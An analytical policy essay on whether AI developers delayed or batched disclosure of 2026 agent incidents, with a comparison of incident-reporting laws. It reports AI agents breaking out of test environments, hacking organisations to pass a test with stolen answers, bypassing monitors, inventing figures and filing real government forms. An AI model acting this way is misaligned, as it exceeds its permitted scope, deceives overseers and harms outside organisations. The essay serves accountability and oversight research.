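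The last two weeks of the delay are harder to attribute to anyone, because both OpenAI and the Australian government could have told the public from 10 September. However, an email in a general inbox may have taken some time to reach someone who understood it.

OpenAI has since notified many other organisations as it finds signs of its agents in their systems. The total was "dozens" in an update of 25 September and more than 100 in a later one that covered notices sent through 26 September. Zahn counts four Australian government bodies among them in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. Each recipient has a dated message that OpenAI can't change. If enough recipients published the dates, outsiders could check whether OpenAI sent the warnings one by one.

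On 25 September, OpenAI said that its agents had read public information on US Securities and Exchange Commission sites and used Census Bureau data. It found no sign that they had compromised anything. The same day, the research lab Transluce reported that agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. Without detection dates, outsiders still can't tell whether OpenAI was already about to publish or hurried because of Transluce.

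Three days later, Transluce reported failed attempts on Library and Archives Canada's website on 28 May and 9 June. It couldn't confidently link them to OpenAI, so they belong on a list of possible incidents but not in the record of OpenAI's delays.

### Six reports on one day

The six reports OpenAI published on 16 September are the best evidence of batching. OpenAI had known about three of the incidents for 114, 69 and 38 days. The incidents also seem to have had largely separate causes. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes two whose reports can each be understood without the other. In one, a model used an exposed password-like key to look up earnings in a California county and then invented the figures. In the other, a model uploaded a file to the internet just so that it could cite it.

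If the report on the oldest incident needed no more work than the report on the newest, it could have been published on 2 July, 76 days earlier than it was. The report on the newest incident may also have been ready before it was published, in which case the oldest could have been published even earlier.

OpenAI has an innocent explanation for part of the delay. It published the reports together to introduce a new disclosure policy, which covers incidents even if they caused no harm, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Staff may not have regarded some of these events as reportable in May or July, and the company may have decided that they were only when it wrote the policy. But OpenAI also called its earlier disclosures ad hoc and less frequent than ideal, which comes close to conceding that it could have published some of the reports sooner.

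One of the six may not be entirely new. It involves models that used an internal software repository as a message board while looking for missing files, and it resembles the Artifactory episode in the August report. An analyst should check for this kind of overlap before counting six incidents.

Statistical tests add little to these dates. From July to October, OpenAI itself disclosed 1, 2, 7 and 4 incidents a month, counting the US government sites as one and leaving out updates to earlier reports. The index of dispersion is 2.0, and counts at least this uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time. With exact dates, the chance that six of 14 independent disclosures would fall on the same day, out of the 74 working days from 21 July, is less than one in 700,000. This is unsurprising, because OpenAI announced the six together. Only three detection dates are known, which is too few for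 a useful permutation test.

There is also little sign that OpenAI and Anthropic prefer to make announcements on Fridays. Three of their nine main announcements with known dates came on a Friday. If every weekday were equally likely, three or more of the nine would fall on Fridays 26% of the time. The Friday announcements were the last three, and the chance of three announcements all falling on Fridays is 1 in 125, but nobody would have singled out those three before seeing the dates. OpenAI's Friday announcement also came on the day Transluce published, so OpenAI may not have chosen the date freely.

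The four June incidents that OpenAI added in October are weaker evidence of batching, because the company's continuing search of old logs could explain why it disclosed them together.

### Tens of thousands of events under investigation

Mother Jones cited an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had bypassed monitors and guardrails. Axios' sources said most of the incidents were not public and had caused no known harm.

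If these were all separate incidents, the public record would be almost useless as a sample. For example, 30 public incidents out of 30,000 would be 0.1%, and no test of the 30 could show how the developers treated the rest. But the sources were anonymous, and it isn't clear what they counted. The 18,000 posts on the German wiki could count as one incident or 18,000. An automated monitor would probably flag each transcript separately, even if hundreds came from the same faulty test.

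OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by late September, but the cases it had described publicly involved far fewer. By this rough check, the public record is incomplete even if the figure of tens of thousands mostly reflects repeated events.

Calling these events deferred would be premature, because investigators may still be working out what they are. NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* reports that OpenAI has to search about 50 petabytes of data.

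A backlog of that size lets a developer choose which incidents the public hears about first. OpenAI told ITPro that it was prioritising events by severity and type of impact on others. If it does, serious incidents should have shorter disclosure lags than mild ones once the review is over.

### Verdict on each case

The lags below use the dates in the first table. A range means that the exact day is unknown.

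| Case | Days from occurrence to detection | Days from detection to public disclosure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: early break-outs | About 14 | About 92 | Late, but deferral not shown; poor internal communication is more likely |
| OpenAI: German wiki | At least 28, if the network visit marks detection | Up to 75 | Non-disclosure likely until outsiders published; length uncertain |
| OpenAI: Australian portal | About 50 | About 30 to the government and 45 to the public | Deferral of the notification shown, by OpenAI's own account |
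| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 8 | 2 | Neither |
| OpenAI: two outside tests | Unknown for one, up to 9 for the other | 6 and 1 | Neither |
| OpenAI: six reports | Unknown | 38 to 114 for the three known dates | Batching shown; deferral plausible for the oldest |
| OpenAI: US government sites | Unknown | Unknown | Too few dates to judge |
| OpenAI: four June incidents | One to three months for three | Unknown | Neither shown |
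| Anthropic: first three | 85 to 114 for the oldest | 6 | Neither; a retrospective review explains the grouping |
| Anthropic: fourth | 182 to 242 | 9 to 39 | Neither shown |
| Anthropic: October group | Up to about 150 | About 11 | Neither shown, if staff found every case in late September |
| Google: Gemini | 57 to 91 | 49 to 53 | Non-disclosure shown until the press asked |
| Meta | Unknown | 5 to 9 | Neither shown |

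## Reporting rules that expose or prevent batching

Many detection dates from 2026 are unknown because no rule clearly required AI developers to publish them. Three US states, the European Union and the White House have rules or requests for incident reports, which differ in when a report is due and which dates it must contain.

The tables below compare these reporting rules. The California rows follow the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The New York rows, on the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, follow IRMI, an insurance publisher. The Illinois rows, on SB 315, mostly follow a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments.

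| Rule | Event to report | Deadline | Recipient | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from determination or from reasonable belief | Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from learning of it | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
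| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| White House demand | Incidents involving a developer's models | Immediately | Federal officials | 9 October 2026 |
| Federal voluntary practices | Control incidents and near misses | No fixed number of days | Federal agencies, affected parties and, where appropriate, the public | 16 October 2026 |

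| Rule | Dates the report must contain | What officials or developers publish | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Date of the incident | Anonymised, aggregated yearly report from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Date of the incident | Anonymised, aggregated yearly report from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Date of the incident | Summary and redacted version of a yearly audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
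| EU AI Act and code of practice | Start and end of the incident, under the code | Some enforcement measures | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| White House demand | None specified | Nothing specified | None announced |
| Federal voluntary practices | Timelines, for affected parties | Details, where appropriate | None |

All three states also require a report to the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident puts lives at imminent risk.

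The state laws share one definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone
- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that leads to death or injury
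- a model's deception of its own developer to get round controls, if this happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a material increase in catastrophic risk.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

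OpenAI has also set itself targets of six and twelve business days, or at least 8 and 16 calendar days. Nobody can fine it for missing them, but if it had met even the longer one, measured from detection, it would have published the oldest of its six September reports by 10 June, 98 days earlier than it did.

### The Hugging Face break-in under these rules

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, only one of the three state laws, California's, was in force. Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI, that the California law arguably did not require a report.

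Nobody was hurt, so only the category about deception could apply, and the break-in had to meet all of its conditions. Arnold and Llerena accept that the agents may have deceived OpenAI, because they tried to pass its test with stolen answers after getting around its restrictions. But the agents may instead have used every available means without hiding anything. The test was designed to measure hacking skills in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the break-in arguably met the condition about tests. The hardest condition to meet was the increase in catastrophic risk, since an intrusion with limited financial damage and no injuries is far less serious than 50 deaths.

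This reading seems right, but a developer may need a full investigation to know whether its model was deceptive, and the law requires a report only if it was. To judge this in July, officials would have needed the account of earlier break-outs that OpenAI published on 26 August.

Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that no AI break-out had yet clearly met the states' definition. The choice between a 15-day and a 72-hour deadline may therefore not matter for incidents like those of 2026, because neither would apply.

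In Europe, OpenAI did report the break-in to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. The AI Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. It is still unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches, but the guidance isn't binding.

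The AI Office has also used its power to demand information. According to Mondaq, it sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers began. One set covered model safety and security, independent evaluations, and monitoring of models on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. The Commission has not named the recipients of the safety requests, but its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

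The topics Mondaq lists don't include incident dates, but a later request could ask for them. A developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, which makes these requests stronger than Representative Casar's letters asking Anthropic what its staff had noticed. Requests come before formal proceedings. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model, order corrective measures or, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

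### When the reporting period starts

California gives developers 15 days to report, counted from "discovering the critical safety incident". Suppose an engineer notices on 1 March that a model has switched off a monitor, and the company's lawyers decide on 1 April that this was deception of the kind the law covers. The report is due on 16 March if discovery means noticing the event, but on 16 April if it means recognising that the event was a critical safety incident. A developer would prefer the second reading, because it could then postpone the deadline by delaying its own decision.

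New York's wording handles this better. The 72 hours run either from when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or from when it learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has. If the earlier of the two starts the clock, as seems intended, a developer can't gain time by delaying its determination.

Neither law specifies whose knowledge starts the reporting period. In May, one OpenAI team saw that agents had broken out of their test environment, but the leaders responsible for the July response say they didn't know. The period would have begun in May if it starts when any employee notices, but it might not have begun until July if it starts when senior management finds out. NHTSA avoided this ambiguity by asking Tesla when any employee first learned of each crash. An AI law could use the same standard and extend it to contractors, since an outside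 company such as Irregular may run the tests.

The more basic weakness is that California and New York don't require a report to include the date the developer discovered the incident, so an official can't tell from the report whether it arrived on time. They require the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Suppose California receives a report on 20 June that gives the incident date as 1 March. The developer reported with five days to spare if it discovered the incident on 10 June, but 92 days late if it discovered it on 5 March.

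Adding the detection and determination dates to the form would let officials compare each lag with the deadline and check for bunching just before it. A developer could still give a false date, but doing so in an official report is riskier than omitting the date, because a log entry or a former employee's account could later show it was false.

### A short first notice

Developers often say they waited to report an incident because they were still investigating, and sometimes this is true. A rule can keep the investigation from delaying the warning by requiring a brief notice immediately and a full account later. Arnold and Llerena propose this for cases where detailed reporting would interfere with stopping the harm. The EU code has a similar sequence, with updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the developer resolves the incident. California and New York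 let developers amend their reports but don't require them to.

First notices make batching much easier to recognise. Suppose a developer detects incidents on 1 March, 1 April and 1 May and publishes one report on all three on 15 May. If it had to notify the regulator within 72 hours of detecting each incident, the regulator would have notices dated no later than 4 March, 4 April and 4 May. The joint report could still be a reasonable way to explain the incidents, but by then the regulator would have known about the first one for more than two months.

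A deadline also limits how long a developer can lawfully wait for a second incident to report alongside the first. If it detects reportable incidents independently at an average rate of r a day, the chance of detecting at least one more within L days is

1 − e^(−rL)

For a developer that detects two a month on average, the results are:

| Time allowed after detection | Average number of further incidents | Chance of at least one |
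|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 0.2 | 18% |
| 15 days | 1 | 63% |
| 90 days | 6 | 99.8% |

New York's deadline would leave little opportunity for batching, while California's would often allow two incidents to be reported together. With a quarterly deadline, almost every report could be part of a batch.

If developers report suspicious events early and only one in ten turns out to be reportable, officials will receive ten notices for each real incident and may stop reading them carefully. Developers might also file a vague notice to meet the deadline, then treat later discoveries as covered by it. Giving each notice a number and a one-line description of a particular event would make this harder. OpenAI has already accepted the need for early notice in its apology over the Australian Medicare portal.

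### One record for each incident

A report that covers several incidents under one date is nearly useless for detecting batching. The EU code lets a developer add similar serious incidents that occur during the reporting period to the report on the first one, as long as it meets the first one's deadline. This seems harmless if the report gives each incident its own date. Otherwise, a regulator can't tell whether the developer found them within days of each other or over several weeks.

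Deciding what counts as one incident is hard. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. A single record dated May would hide that the behaviour was still happening three months later, but 20 separate records would make one faulty test look much more serious than it was.

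A workable rule might require a new record for each affected organisation and each separate cause, giving the dates of the first and last events and the number of events. The visa applications would be one record of 20 events. Anthropic's first three intrusions would be three records, because they affected three organisations, but they would share a cause number. An analyst could count the records by organisation or by cause and check whether a batch appears in both counts.

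### Reports that nothing happened

Under the rules in California and New York, a developer with no critical safety incident files no incident report. The absence of a report could therefore mean that the developer had no such incident or that it is hiding one. In Dye's model, this kind of uncertainty lets managers withhold bad news.

Nil returns remove much of that uncertainty by requiring the developer to state at regular intervals that it knows of no unreported incidents. Staying silent is then a violation, so a developer that wants to hide an incident has to make a false statement. If it later reports an incident with a detection date before its last nil return, the two documents contradict each other and no statistical test is needed. For example, a signed nil return on 24 August would have put on record whether Anthropic knew of its fourth intrusion when it replied to Casar that day.

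Nil returns also help analysts interpret a count of zero. A month with no reports could mean that nothing happened, or that the developer found incidents and hasn't reported them yet. With a nil return, an analyst knows that the developer claimed to have found none, although some may be undetected.

A nil return, which states that there were no incidents to report, is easy to sign without checking. An executive who hasn't asked the testing teams can honestly say that he knows of none. The return would therefore need to name the person who asked, the teams that answered and the logs they searched. California already requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, so adding a statement about incidents would probably take little extra work.

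### Near misses

Three of the four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm, so a near miss can qualify only under the fourth, deception. In their October practices, the federal agencies go further and ask developers to voluntarily share information on control near misses with NIST and the National Security Agency, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper Hoefer cites from the AI governance think tank GovAI, also recommends extending reporting rules to near misses.

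Near-miss reporting mainly helps people who test the timing of reports by giving them more data. Detecting even a large fall in prompt disclosure takes about 80 incidents, which would take 16 years to accumulate for a developer with five a year. If the developer also reported 40 near misses a year, it would reach 80 reports in less than two years.

The result would mostly describe near misses, though, and a developer might report these promptly while holding back serious incidents. Comparing reporting delays for the two groups could reveal this. If near misses typically reach the regulator in 10 days and incidents with victims take 60, officials have good reason to ask why, although the serious cases may simply be harder to investigate.

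The volume of reports is a bigger problem. If OpenAI and Anthropic are examining tens of thousands of events, separate reports on all of them would overwhelm any agency. Developers could instead send one record for each kind of repeated event, with dates and a count. They would also need a clearer threshold than the federal definition of a near miss, because two careful engineers could disagree about whether an event meets that definition.

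When reporting is voluntary, a developer that reports 50 near misses looks more dangerous than a rival that reports none, even if the only difference is better monitoring. Near-miss counts are therefore a poor way to rank developers, and using them that way would discourage reporting.

### Preserved logs and outside audits

The federal practices call for tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs that let investigators reconstruct what an agent did. These logs show when an event occurred. To show when it was detected, the developer also has to keep the alert, message or transcript review that first drew someone's attention to it. An auditor can then look for an earlier mention than the one the developer reported.

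An auditor needn't check every case to make false dates risky. Suppose a developer reports 20 incidents and has recorded a late detection date for three of them. If the auditor picks five incidents at random and always finds a false date when there is one, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (17 × 16 × 15 × 14 × 13) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) = 60%

With ten incidents, the chance rises to 89%. For a developer with only five or six, the auditor should check them all.

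This kind of audit covers only incidents the developer has reported. To find others, the auditor has to search the logs independently, which is much more work. Even Anthropic's own search missed some transcripts, and so missed a fourth intrusion.

Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Each year from 2028, developers must hire an auditor who has no financial interest in them, and a summary and a redacted report become public within 30 days. The audits would help expose late reporting only if auditors check when staff first noticed each incident and the redactions leave those dates readable.

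Organisations also have to keep logs until somebody needs them. Anthropic detected its fourth intrusion at least 182 days after it happened, so an organisation that keeps access logs for 90 days would have had none left to compare with Anthropic's account. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, advises organisations to keep such logs for longer and to treat an agent's own account as a claim rather than evidence. Mitiga could profit from this advice, but the Philadelphia and German wiki cases support it, because in both the affected party's records supplied dates. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI incidents.

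### Notice to affected parties

The state laws direct most reports to government offices, so an organisation whose systems a model has entered may not find out unless the developer chooses to tell it or an official does. Under the federal practices, developers would notify every party whose systems their agents compromised, including those that were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the people handling the response.

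Each notice gives someone outside the company a dated copy. If OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations included the date it found each intrusion, recipients could compare them to see whether OpenAI had warned each organisation a few days after finding the intrusion or had sent many warnings on one day. A regulator could make this comparison easier by requiring a case number on every notice, because two recipients might otherwise not realise they were describing the same incident.

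Notices also limit the developer's control over publication, as in the Philadelphia case. A developer that has warned ten organisations can't count on all of them to stay quiet until it has prepared a joint announcement.

The Mitiga co-founder estimates that about half of the roughly 30 incidents developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. He criticises the federal agencies for writing their practices mainly for AI developers and not for the organisations that the developers' agents enter. The criticism is only partly fair, because the practices tell developers to warn those organisations. But the National Law Review's summary mentions no deadline for the warning. OpenAI waited 84 days after the intrusion in Australia before emailing the government, which shows why a deadline would help.

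Warnings between developers could provide similar evidence. Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, although it is unclear how they use it. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes such continuous exchanges from a formal report to a designated authority. These exchanges can't replace reports, because the public and the affected party may never see the warnings. But if a developer warned another company about an incident in May, then told the regulator in September that it had discovered the incident in August, an investigator could find the May warning in the other company's records.

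### Published records and yearly totals

Most of these improvements would help regulators, but outsiders would benefit only if officials published information from the reports. Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed, and New York will do the same from 2028. The incident reports themselves are exempt from both states' public-records laws.

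A yearly total shows almost nothing about when incidents were reported, because twelve incidents could mean one report a month or two batches of six. California's report covers incidents reviewed since the previous report, so its total also depends on how quickly officials review them. If a batch arrives in December and officials review it in January, it will count towards the following year's report.

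Officials could publish much more without naming anyone:

| What officials publish | What outsiders can test |
|---|---|
| Yearly total | Changes from year to year, if definitions and reporting habits stay the same |
| Yearly total and median lag from detection to notification | A general slowdown, but not a few very late reports |
| Counts by month of detection and month of notification | Grouped reports, changing delays and the number of reports still to come |
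| One record per incident, with its dates and a code for each developer | All of the tests, including the shuffling of lags and the staircase |

The monthly counts would form a reporting triangle. They might be the best compromise where individual records are too sensitive, although combining counts from several developers can hide batching by one of them.

Anonymity would be hard to protect because there are so few frontier developers. A reader who knows that OpenAI had a serious incident in July can probably identify it in a table with one entry for July, whether or not the table gives each developer a code. Officials could publish the records a year late or hide the smallest counts. A year's delay would be acceptable for studying batching, because an analyst has to wait for late reports anyway, but records published that late would be a poor way to warn the public about a current danger.

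Officials could also lose dates when they share reports with each other. California and New York may both let a developer follow an approved federal reporting rule instead of their own. New York then requires a copy of each federal report when it is filed. California can approve a federal rule under which it receives no reports, and it would then have no date of its own to compare.

### The case for periodic, aggregated reports

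Arnold and Llerena want developers to report many more kinds of incident, and would accept slower reports in return. They would keep fast reporting for the most severe cases, but think many others, including events like the Hugging Face break-in, could have longer deadlines so that developers could concentrate on stopping the harm before writing the account. METR, which they cite, has similarly argued that periodic reports save time and avoid the temptation to rush an assessment before a model launch.

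They would also let companies anonymise and aggregate reports, so that governments could gather information without punishing developers for finding their own problems. This argument is serious because a company that volunteers details now faces more scrutiny than one that says little. A rule that makes reporting easy and fairly safe might bring in incidents that would otherwise stay private, and even an analyst concerned about batching should prefer late reports of those incidents to none.

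Periodic reporting makes batching normal. If a developer detects incidents at a steady rate and reports every 90 days, the regulator learns of them an average of 45 days after detection. With yearly reports, the average delay is about six months. If the reports are also hard to find, as the FDA's old quarterly summaries of device malfunctions were, the public may wait for years.

A regulator can still detect late disclosure in periodic reports if they list the dates for each incident. Suppose a developer reports on 30 June that it detected incidents on 5 April, 20 May and 24 June. The lags shrink from 86 to 41 to 6 days because all three incidents were reported on the same scheduled date. The regulator can still check whether the developer left an incident out of the first report in which it belonged. If the September report includes another incident detected on 10 May, the developer has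 to explain why it wasn't in the June report. The regulator could not check this if the June report gave only the number of incidents that quarter.

Reporting when each incident happened and who first noticed it adds little work, because a developer that has investigated the incident properly already knows both. Combining reports saves more work on the descriptions, and a regulator could reasonably accept one description for 200 similar events.

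A longer deadline is harder to accept for incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face apparently didn't know whose agent had attacked it until OpenAI said so, and an organisation in that position needs the information within days to protect its systems. Giving the developer longer to report to the government is defensible only if it must warn the affected party immediately.

### Candid reports as evidence in court

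The dates that would reveal a delayed disclosure could also help a plaintiff. Hoefer points out that a candid report may explain what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. This information helps prevent the next incident, but it could also help a regulator or prosecutor prove what the company knew. A developer that fears this may write less down or pass everything through its lawyers.

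The National Law Review notes that the federal practices don't mention legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with a lawyer from disclosure in court. It suggests that companies have lawyers direct investigations and after-action reports, where appropriate, to preserve it. If developers follow this advice, outsiders may never see the developers' own explanations of a delay.

Fear of lawsuits is a better reason to protect a company's analysis of an incident than to leave dates out of the report. In US law, privilege generally protects what a company told its lawyers, not the underlying facts, so a plaintiff could often use a lawsuit to find out when an engineer noticed an incident. A mandatory form with five dates would therefore reveal fairly little that a court couldn't obtain anyway, but without protection, companies might not discuss their mistakes frankly at all.

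Legislators have mostly chosen to protect reports through confidentiality, which is only a partial protection. Exempting reports from public-records laws keeps them from journalists and competitors, but doesn't by itself stop a court from ordering a developer to produce them, or keep them from officials who can impose penalties. Illinois developers report directly to the attorney general, and New York's office has to consider passing reports to that state's attorney general.

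Leniency would address the fear of penalties more directly. Wei and Heim observe that a voluntary system meant for learning won't work if the threat of fines keeps people from using it. They found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. They suggest running separate systems, such as a voluntary one for learning, modelled on US aviation's, and another in which citizens' reports can lead to audits.

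A regulator could promise AI developers a lower penalty for the underlying failure if they report it within 72 hours of detection, and no reduction if they report it later. This would give developers a new reason to record a later detection date, so the reduction should depend on logs that support the date.

California is already somewhat lenient, because it penalises a failure to report an incident and not the incident itself. But a developer can also be penalised for breaking its own published safety framework, and an honest incident report might be the best evidence that it did.

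The penalties for not reporting incidents look weak. Six unreported incidents could cost a large developer up to $6 million in California and, if all six were separate violations, up to $16 million in New York. Both sums are small compared with the difference in market losses that Foerderer and Schuetz found between data breaches announced on average news days and those announced on busy ones. The severity of a violation affects the penalty, but the maximum doesn't rise with each day of delay, so a developer that is already a week late may see little reason to hurry.

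Staff can report a delay when the company has reasons not to. California bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the attorney general or federal authorities about a violation of the law, which includes a missed reporting deadline. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who used it every month, and share the reports with directors and officers at least once a quarter. These reports create a dated record of what staff knew, and after a quarter it would be hard for senior managers to claim they weren't told.

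These protections have the same gap as the reporting rules, because they cover only violations of the law and specific, substantial dangers from catastrophic risk. An engineer who had noticed the agents' message board at OpenAI in May might have thought it strange and worth reporting, but would have struggled to show that it met either test.

Aviation relies on staff much more heavily. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reached the agency's reporting systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added information to another 7% that others had already filed. For AI incidents, those overlapping reports could be the most valuable, because a second person's account of the same event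 would give investigators another date to compare with the company's.
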